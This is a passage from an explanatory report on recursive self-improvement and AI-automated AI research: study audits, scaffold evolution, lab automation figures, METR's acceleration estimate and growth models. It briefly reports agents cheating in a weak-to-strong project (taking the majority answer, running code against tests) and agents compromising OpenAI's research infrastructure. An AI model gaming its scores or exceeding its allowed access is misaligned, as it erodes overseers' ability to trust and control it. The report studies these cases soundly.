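Zhu and colleagues keep the models and the program that runs the agents fixed, leaving those parts of the loop for future work. They suggest that the accumulated notes could eventually be used to train the model, which would carry changes in the scaffold over into the weights.

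### What would show that the improver has improved

Scores like these don't show whether a system also got better at making improvements. The audit by Chen and colleagues is the most systematic attempt to find out how often researchers test this. They searched for preprints posted up to 17 October 2026 with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract, and found 173, all but 20 from 2026. Of these, 114 reported results from running an improvement loop, and 90 described their own system as recursive self-improvement.

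For each claim that such a study might make, the audit sets out what would support it, and counts the studies that reported a suitable test:

| Claim | Test that would support it | Studies reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| The final system is better | Tasks that played no part in choosing changes | 54 of 90 |
| Gains add up over rounds | Independent scores at successive rounds | 27 of the 45 making the claim |
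| The loop works repeatedly | Two or more full runs, each independently scored | 20 of 90 |
| The improver is better | Old and new improvers given the same starting system and budget | 4 of the 26 making the claim |
| Gains in the improver are growing | The previous test, repeated over time | Not counted |

Two systems with equal scores may not be equally easy to improve, so equal starting scores are not enough for a fair comparison of two improvers. Suppose two agents both score zero, and any improver would add 10 points to the first and 80 to the second. If an old improver works on the first agent and a new one works on the second, the new improver will look eight times better, even though the two improvers are equally good.

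Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 made some comparison, and the new process did better in 22 of them. But most of these comparisons didn't directly test whether the new improver was better than the old one. Seven compared a full run in which the improver could change with one in which it couldn't, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. This tests whether changing the improver helps over a whole run, but the two runs soon have different agents to improve. Nine made other comparisons, such as with a frozen evaluator or a rival method. The other seven started the old and new improvers from the same system, but three of those didn't report whether the budgets were equal.

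STOP is one of the four that passed, but its result was mixed because its improver got worse with weaker models. MetaRSI, from 2026, also passed. Its test used two copies of a finished system, with the original improver working on one and the updated improver on the other. The original added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. This is direct evidence that the improver got better, though only for one update.

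*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) calls such a comparison an "ignition test", because gains can accelerate only if discovered agents are better than their predecessors at improving agents. Its system, AIDE², first spent 50 steps developing a new agent. The researchers then had the new agent and the original human-designed one each spend 50 steps improving the same starting agent, in three runs each. The two groups finished at 0.780 and 0.782. The study calls the result inconclusive because so few runs can't reliably detect a modest difference.

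The audit also has weaknesses. An AI assistant did the first round of classification, and a human coder classified a random sample of the same studies. Where the two disagreed, a third reader sided with the human in 174 of 177 cases. In that sample, only 45% of the self-described RSI studies tested on tasks that hadn't been used for selection, compared with 60% in the full count. The figure of four in 26 is more reliable, because an independent human coder checked all those comparisons. In most of the other 22 cases, the researchers never ran the test, so nobody knows whether their improvers got better.

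### Whether the gains soon run out

Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), expects gains from this route to level off quickly. Redesigning a scaffold, the code around the model, may take only seconds, while designing a better pretraining run takes months, so scaffolds can go through many more rounds of redesign in the same time. But scaffolds are only a tiny part of what makes an AI system good at AI research. Ord thinks an agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold around the same model might make some improvements but is very unlikely to take off.

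He offers this as a judgement and doesn't prove it, but there is a good reason for it. Many scaffold changes help a model use abilities it already has. Suppose a model solves a task on 20% of attempts, and its scaffold lets it try several times and always recognises a correct solution. The success rate is 36% with two attempts, 59% with four, 83% with eight and 97% with sixteen. Further attempts add almost nothing, and no number of attempts helps with a task the model can never solve. Better editing tools have a similar limit, because once the model stops wasting attempts on clumsy edits, an even better editor has little to fix.

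Zhang and colleagues tested their evolved scaffolds with models other than those used in the original runs, which helps to separate what the scaffold contributes from what the model does:

| Benchmark | Model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot | o3-mini (original run) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
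| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The Polyglot results support Ord. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting scaffold raised the score slightly more than the whole evolutionary run did, and the evolved scaffold then added only about one point. Gains this small are weak evidence that the improvements generalise, although the researchers take these results as evidence that they do. On SWE-bench, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor in the starting scaffold but scored three times as high in the evolved one. A scaffold can therefore limit a model's performance, and removing that limit can raise its score substantially.

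The curves also tend to flatten. In the version where the starting agent made every edit, gains tapered off quickly. The full system kept improving for longer, and the researchers leave open whether it would have continued to improve beyond 80 steps.

Later systems have reached much higher scores on the tasks they evolve on, with smaller gains elsewhere. Chen and colleagues report that the Mendel Gödel Machine went from 50.8% to 93.2% on its 60 Polyglot tasks, while the resulting scaffold added 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other coding benchmarks. In RRSI, another scaffold-evolving project, the version that scored highest on its own tasks, at 92.8, scored within a point of the unevolved scaffold on unfamiliar tasks. A score above 90% would soon level off even if the agent kept improving, so a plateau doesn't prove that the scaffold has run out of improvements. The weak transfer is better evidence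 of that, because scores on the other tasks still had plenty of room to rise.

Ord's argument is weaker for a scaffold that collects information. Recursa's notes contain facts that the model never learned in training, and more notes could keep helping as long as there are new documents to read and the model can find the right note. But knowing more about a law firm's files doesn't make an agent better at improving agents.

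A new model can also restart the process, because it may need a different scaffold or may do by itself what the old scaffold did for it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that newer models already allow simpler scaffolds on current coding benchmarks, though they expect tools, external memory and parallel work to remain useful on harder tasks. They also point out that an agent able to rewrite its own code could in principle rewrite the script that trains its model, but they left that out because of the computing power it would take.

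## Models doing the research that builds the next model

The script that trains a language model is an ordinary program, and agents at the leading AI companies now write and edit much of that kind of code. Running a new script produces new weights, and if the result is a better model, the company can use that model to work on the next script.

An agent can do research on the next model without understanding its own weights, just as human researchers improve models whose weights they don't understand. A researcher changes things that people wrote, such as the training code, the mix of texts, or the schedule for how far each training step moves the weights, then trains a small model and checks its prediction error. If the error falls, the researcher keeps the change, even if no one can explain why it helped. An agent can work with the same files and the same error measurement. Because that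 measurement comes from a real training run on outside data, the loop isn't closed, and the proofs of model collapse don't cover it.

### The development cycle

Work on a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, goes through roughly six stages:

1. Idea: choosing a problem and a change that might help.
2. Code: writing the change and the tools to test it.
3. Experiment: trying it, usually on small models.
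4. Interpretation: deciding whether the result is real and what to try next.
5. Full training run: combining the changes that worked and training the large model.
6. Evaluation: testing the finished model for ability and danger, then deciding whether to release it.

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, divides the cycle more finely, into over sixty tasks, and rates how much current AI automates each one. The scale runs from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large chunks of the task under close direction. At level 4, it leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective.

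Anthropic uses this scale to track its own work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) notes that humans supervise even the work Claude leads.

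OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the tokens produced by its researchers' agents into Epoch AI's six categories. In January, most tokens went into code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. Token counts probably understate planning, since a decision to drop a project may take only one sentence.

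### Writing the code

Models have taken over coding more fully than any other stage. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but their estimate also counts scripts and experimental code.

The amount of code is a poor measure of progress. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Claude writes much of that code while the engineer directs and reviews, and the number of lines doesn't show how good the code is.

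How often the code works is better evidence. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded without needing correction 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another copy of Claude judged whether it had succeeded. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else, and it found the debugging setting responsible in about two hours, which would normally have taken two to three days. Many of the company's staff think Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about equal.

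Models still often need human help with long tasks. At OpenAI, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The company says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

### Experiments with a fixed goal

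Anthropic gives each new model the same exercise. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing a fixed set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about a 52-fold speed-up. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

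The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so a 52-fold gain is unlikely on code that engineers have already tuned. The human comparison also covers only about a day's work, and a person with a month might get much further.

The increase from 3 to 52 is more informative than either number alone because the old and new models started from the same code with the same goal. This resembles the like-for-like test of improvers that Chen and colleagues found in only four of 26 studies. The increase supports the second premise of the bootstrapping argument, that better models do the work better, at least where someone has already set the goal. It doesn't show a system improving itself unaided, because people directed the development of each new Claude.

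Google has used a similar loop on its production code with AlphaEvolve, a coding agent powered by its language model, Gemini. According to Google Cloud, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and an evolutionary procedure chooses which versions to combine and change next. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications, which made an important routine in Gemini 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

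Speeding up one part of training may barely shorten the whole. A routine that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If that cut total training time by 1%, the routine accounted for only about 5% of that time, and even an infinitely fast version could save no more than that.

AlphaEvolve also sped up one version of FlashAttention, a routine that many language models use, by up to 32.5%, and its job-scheduling method recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 engineers were regularly using the system to design the next generation of Google's AI chips, which will include a circuit the system proposed. Gemini is therefore helping to make its own successors cheaper to train. Each of these savings provides only weak feedback, though, because training a model 1% faster does very little to make the next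 AlphaEvolve better at finding savings.

Faster code can leave the finished model no more capable. A public experiment based on Karpathy's "autoresearch" project has agents look for changes that produce a better model. An agent edits the script that trains a small language model, runs it, and keeps the change if the new model predicts unseen text better. The score is in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. *AutoScientists* (2026) compares several setups on a model with 87 million weights:

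| Setup | Experiments | Changes kept | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting script | | | 0.998 |
| One agent | 83 | 15 | 0.9773 |
| Team of six experimenters and three analysts | 71 | 11 | 0.9777 |
| The same team without analysts | 50 | 7 | 0.9817 |

The single agent lowered the score by about 2%, and more than four in five of its experiments brought no improvement. The setups ran different numbers of experiments, so the table doesn't show which is best. Some of the gain may be luck, because the agents kept whatever beat the best score so far. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026), which uses the same kind of benchmark, allows each experiment five minutes on one high-end chip. At that rate, an agent could run 83 experiments overnight, in about seven hours.

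John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Fortune that efforts like Karpathy's have brought minor improvements and no big creative leaps. That is a fair description of these results, but small improvements can add up if they still work on larger models. Finding out whether they do requires larger and more expensive runs.

### A research project from start to finish

In the weak-to-strong project, agents had to come up with the ideas as well. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

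PGR = (a − w) / (s − w)

Here w is the weak model's accuracy, s is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers, and a is the strong model's accuracy after training with only the weak model's help. If w is 60% and s is 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 70% recovers half the gap.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people would prefer. The weak model had 0.5 billion weights and the strong one 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents proposed their own methods, ran experiments, shared findings and code with each other, and sent their predictions to a server that returned a score. They recovered 97% of the gap after five days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

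Many of the agents' methods combined known ideas in new ways. One kept the half of the training examples whose labels best matched how the strong model grouped similar texts. Another used epiplexity, the measure of learnable structure described earlier, to decide which labels to trust. Wen and colleagues say the agents succeeded in many directions that the human researchers had expected to fail.

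The comparison with the two researchers is somewhat uneven, because they tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many answers as they liked, so some of their high scores could be luck. But luck can't explain most of the gain, because the best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, two tasks that were kept out of the search. The second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but made results worse on coding.

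The result did not transfer cleanly to a production model. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that the trial, which tested only one idea, was too simple, but also warns that the agents tend to exploit features specific to the models and data they work with. This is a serious weakness for recursive self-improvement, because it is practical for agents to search only on small models, while their discoveries matter most on large ones.

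The agents also cheated. On mathematics problems, one found that the most common answer was usually right and had the strong model choose it, ignoring the weak model. On coding problems, one ran the programs against tests to get the answers. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. Capping submissions helped only when the cap was very strict, such as ten in hundreds of hours.

Wen and colleagues had picked a problem with a single objective score, built the datasets and removed the shortcuts they could find. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered a little under three times as much of the gap as the human researchers had. Giving the agents a detailed workflow hurt their results overall, because they worked better when they could design small trials of their own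 before committing to large ones.

### Interpreting results and choosing the next step

In most research the score is less clear, and someone has to decide what a puzzling result means. Anthropic tested how well Claude makes such judgments, using sessions where its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a model did badly on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Various Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

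Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With only 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so many other suggestions would have looked better than theirs, and Claude's score of 64% does not mean that it has better judgement than they do. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. This result also counts against the worry that the judge simply prefers Claude's ideas. At these rates, the model would have the better idea about 24% of the time if a researcher went wrong at one decision in ten.

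Claude could still be a useful adviser at that rate, as long as the researcher can recognise its good suggestions. Running a project alone is harder, because Claude would have to make every decision, including the ones people now make better.

### The full training run and the final evaluation

A failed experiment on a small model wastes a few minutes of computing, but a failed full training run can waste weeks of computing on a large share of a company's chips, so the company has more reason to keep people in charge of full runs. At OpenAI, agents watch training runs and sort out problems with the research infrastructure, and one team has stopped holding office hours for researchers who need such help. People still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

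In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Agents that do more of the research can therefore also delay it if their behaviour forces the company to stop and tighten its controls.

Models now do much of the evaluation. An automated reviewer reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code, and the company estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude's website and missed the rest. Models also grade other models' work, as in the tests described above. A grader that tends to miss the same mistakes as the model it grades may approve them, as Zhou's judges did, so people still need some checks that don't depend on a model's judgment.

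### What people still supply

People choose the problems, define what counts as success, decide which results to trust, and approve the large runs and releases. They also supply the chips and the money. Anthropic describes the remaining human advantage as research taste and judgement. Whether this advantage will limit progress is disputed.

Human attention is already scarce at OpenAI and Anthropic. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had worked less time in total than people. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents there worked six hours for every hour worked by employees in August. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Many instead build tools that show what the agents are doing,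 and hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgement over technical expertise.

Even if people still set the direction, handing the rest of the work to agents can speed up the whole cycle, because each person can steer more projects. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. For the process to run without people, they would also have to hand over the remaining decisions, which are the hardest to write tests for.

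## Whether AI progress has sped up, and how much of it AI caused

If models now do much of the research behind their successors, AI progress should be getting faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the best-informed attempt to check this, estimates that Anthropic improves its models at about twice its earlier pace.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

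METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

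The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Combining benchmarks lets the index track progress for years, because any single benchmark stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. On Epoch AI's ECI, OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scores 147, and GPT-5.2 Pro, from that December, scores 155. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says he could not get a clear explanation of how Anthropic's version differs. His best guess is that it includes more coding and agentic tasks, which he thinks matter more for a feedback loop.

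METR compared how many points Anthropic's models gained per year before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for the choice of analysis, and other choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are. Overall, METR judges the later rate to be "around twice" the earlier one, but would not be surprised by a ratio of 1.3 or 3.

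Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The released models alone could fit that explanation, but including the unreleased ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A jump followed by faster progress still fits. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well.

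Any such ratio also depends on the index's scale. A step from 150 to 160 may not be as useful to a researcher as a step from 130 to 140, so doubling the points gained per year doesn't necessarily double useful progress. Similarly, METR limits its estimate to well-specified tasks because the benchmarks consist mostly of problems with clear answers.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says this estimate is very uncertain. If the figure means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times what it was before. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but thinks causes other than AI probably played a larger part when it began in late 2025.

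Outsiders can't check that guess, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it.

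The redactions matter more because Anthropic's public and private statements differed in tone. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup factor of 1.97.

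Anthropic's safety policy also sets its threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress, but requires that the doubling be plausibly due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

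### A different cause for the same curve

Anthropic may have caught up with a change that OpenAI had made a year earlier. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong, nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's scores on the public index started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up by a similar amount until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

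In nostalgebraist's reading of the data, OpenAI and Anthropic have each sped up only once. If agents had caused Anthropic's doubling, one might expect OpenAI, which also uses them heavily, to have sped up a second time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports part of nostalgebraist's account. It fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and reasoning models were driving it.

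This is a serious alternative to METR's explanation for late 2025, and METR partly concedes it. It is less convincing for the autumn of 2026. At OpenAI, agents have worked more hours than people only since June, so a second speed-up there might not show in released models yet. METR also saw Anthropic's internal figures on reinforcement learning and pretraining, which nostalgebraist did not, and still judged that AI caused most of the current acceleration. But the figures that might settle the question are not public.

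### What a doubling would demand of researchers

Suppose METR is right. Then AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two, argues Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. Her argument rests on five assumptions:

1. AI caused the doubling, or most of it.
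2. A doubling on the index means that "effective compute" grew twice as fast. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, which are known as compute multipliers.
3. Training compute itself kept growing at its old rate.
4. Researchers' labour and computing power for experiments are equally important in finding new compute multipliers, and extra labour can partly make up for scarce experiments.
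5. New multipliers get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Because effective compute is a product, its growth rate is the sum of two growth rates, m for the multipliers and c for training compute. If AI makes overall progress a times as fast while c stays the same, the multipliers have to supply all the extra growth:

m′ / m = a + (a − 1)c/m

If compute and the multipliers used to contribute equally to progress, doubling the rate of progress requires the multipliers to grow three times as fast as before. If compute used to grow half as fast as the multipliers, they need to grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a wider range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

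The fourth assumption turns this into an amount of labour. In the simple economic model that Cotra uses, called Cobb–Douglas, the rate of discovery is

R = k · L^½ · X^½

where L is labour, X is computing power for experiments and k is a constant. With X unchanged, doubling R takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. That gives her range of 4 to 9.

Easy ideas also run out sooner when discovery is faster. Before AI helped much, companies kept up the pace by hiring more people and buying more chips. A faster pace needs faster growth in labour, and since the human workforce is growing at about its usual rate, the boost from AI has to keep rising. Cotra therefore guesses that after several months of fast progress the necessary boost may be about tenfold, as if each researcher lived ten days for every day that passed outside. Ten times as many researchers would get less done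 than this, because they would have to divide and coordinate the work.

The algebra is sound, but small changes in the inputs have large effects on the answer. This table applies the same formulas to METR's range of estimates, assuming that all the acceleration came from AI, that training compute and multipliers used to contribute equally, and that no easy ideas have run out:

| Overall progress | Compute multipliers | Labour needed |
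|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1.2 times as fast | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 2.9 times | 4.8 times | 23 times |

The assumption of equal weights matters just as much. Tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour if labour's weight is 0.5, about five times if it is 0.7, and about 39 times if it is 0.3. Nobody has measured this weight well at a leading AI company. If experiments were a strict bottleneck, no amount of labour would be enough, and a doubling would have to come from something other than labour.

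The inference also works backwards from the result to the cause, so it can't be evidence that AI was the cause. Cotra finds some independent support in informal reports from Anthropic staff, who say internal models speed them up about twelvefold. She calls the match surprisingly good, but says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower than tenfold.

### Why self-reports are weak evidence

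Self-reports of how much AI speeds up work have been wrong before. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers, who did some tasks with AI tools and some without. They took about 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

Models have improved a great deal since then. By February 2026, METR had new data suggesting that recent models speed developers up considerably, but it also warned of a growing problem with the trial method. Such trials need people who will do some of their work without AI, and those who benefit most from AI are the least willing to do so. If they don't take part, the trial understates the effect.

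Surveys rely on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked people how much AI had changed the value of their work. They estimated that AI had multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, it reported that its staff estimated AI made them about 4 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that, taken literally, this would mean the company would do as well without any AI if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, which it calls very unlikely. METR had similar doubts about an earlier Anthropic survey, citing the sample size, the way the questions were framed, and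 how rarely people answer such questions accurately.

Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code almost certainly overstates productivity, as the company itself says, but Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that it still implies each researcher's productivity more than doubled. For example, if coding and all other research work have equal weight in the kind of model Cotra uses, eight times the code yields √8, or about 2.8, times the research. If the other work were a strict bottleneck and had taken up half of everyone's time, total code could at most have doubled.

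Kwa assumes that code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with his conclusion. One reader of his essay described a team that now tests many more product ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as before, which would mean that much of the new code goes into ideas that fail. Code can also pass its tests and still be unusable. METR found in March 2026 that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests.

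A better design would give everyone AI and vary which model they get. METR published a pilot of this kind on 30 November 2026. It randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. Nobody has to give up AI in such a trial, and anyone can measure the finished script's running time. The trial can estimate how much more a newer model helps than an older one, which is what matters for a feedback loop. A full answer would need much longer tasks, including some in which participants also choose the problem.

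### OpenAI's record of prediction error

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a measure of progress that doesn't depend on opinions or benchmark questions. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, reported how well the company's models predict unseen text after pretraining. The measure, log-perplexity or pretraining loss, is

loss = −(1/n) · Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

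The loss is the average, over n tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model that always gave the actual next token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the record with a METR colleague. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out data from OpenAI's own code. The points fit two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Before then the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by about 0.156, or 7.1 times as fast. The usual scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each further tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by less than the one before.

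OpenAI's pretraining clearly changed, but AI doing research may have had little to do with it. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user explains the change with facts that were already public. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and around March 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, described a new model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ideas that people had worked out, and used computing power it had not been able to use well before. The poster calls this the null hypothesis to beat, which seems right.

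The long flat stretch in the record supports this explanation. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The factor of seven comes from comparing the recent pace with an unusually slow period. The post also reports concerns that the scores may have shifted when OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o, and that the test set is small. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though the post's author doubts it.

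Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, which produced most of the earlier gains. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In 2026, by contrast, loss has broken sharply from its trend, while the broader capability indices have not. METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how well models use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

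Pachocki expects that a burst of new pretraining methods, discovered partly by AI, could arrive as early as 2027. If so, the faster fall in 2026 may be due mostly to people's work, and AI's effect on the curve is still to come.

### Discoveries outside the companies

If models had become much better at research in general, public discoveries should be arriving faster too. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for a change in the rate of three kinds of discovery around January 2026.

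Reports of security flaws rose steeply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 6 reported flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. AI found at least 18 of the 39. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used grew much more slowly, so the rise in reports may exaggerate the practical effect. However, attacks often come months or years after a flaw is reported.

In mathematics, the number of new combinatorics preprints doubled between January and July, and AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists. METR called this acceleration likely but hard to measure.

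The third kind, making algorithms more efficient, is the closest to what a self-improving language model would need. METR followed seven long-running series and found no clear acceleration. In one, people compete to train a small language model to a given loss in the shortest time on fixed hardware. Since 2019 they have cut the time about 700-fold, and the five contributions credited to AI account for a fairly small part of that. In another, the chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of a faster pace in 2026. METR found the lack of clear acceleration puzzling, because researchers had reported that a simple system could beat the best known results on several optimisation problems at trivial cost.

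AI companies may be finding such improvements and keeping them secret. They have better models and far more computing power than the hobbyists in a public contest. People have also spent much more money on using AI to look for security flaws than to speed up chess programs. The public data therefore can't refute METR's estimate for Anthropic. But they are evidence against the idea that today's models speed up every kind of research with a measurable goal, and they make it harder to attribute Anthropic's doubling to agents' general skill at optimisation.

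### One speed-up or a continuing one

These measurements bear mainly on the middle three of the five claims set out at the beginning. Anthropic's models have kept improving over several generations while each helped to build the next, which is good evidence of repeated gain by a system of people and models. If METR is right about AI's share, the models' growing contribution has also made that system better at improving models, which is the third claim, improvement of the improver. However, nobody has compared an old and a new Claude at building a successor.

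Acceleration is self-sustaining only if the pace of progress keeps rising, rather than doubling once, and if faster growth in people or computing power isn't the cause. METR's finding about training compute is some evidence that the second condition holds. There is very little evidence on the first, because a year of scores from a handful of models can't distinguish a line that became steeper once from a curve that is still bending upwards. nostalgebraist interprets the scores as two straight lines, which would mean the pace rose only once.

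If Anthropic's doubling came from a new training method, the slope should stay roughly the same in 2027, or gradually fall as the method's gains run out. If it came mostly from AI doing research, better models should steepen the slope again that year, unless new ideas are getting harder to find just as quickly.

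## When each improvement is enough to sustain the next

Whether acceleration can sustain itself depends on whether better AI adds to research effort faster than further improvements get harder to find.

### The growth equation

Most recent models of this process start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general:

dA/dt = k · L^λ · A^(1 − β)

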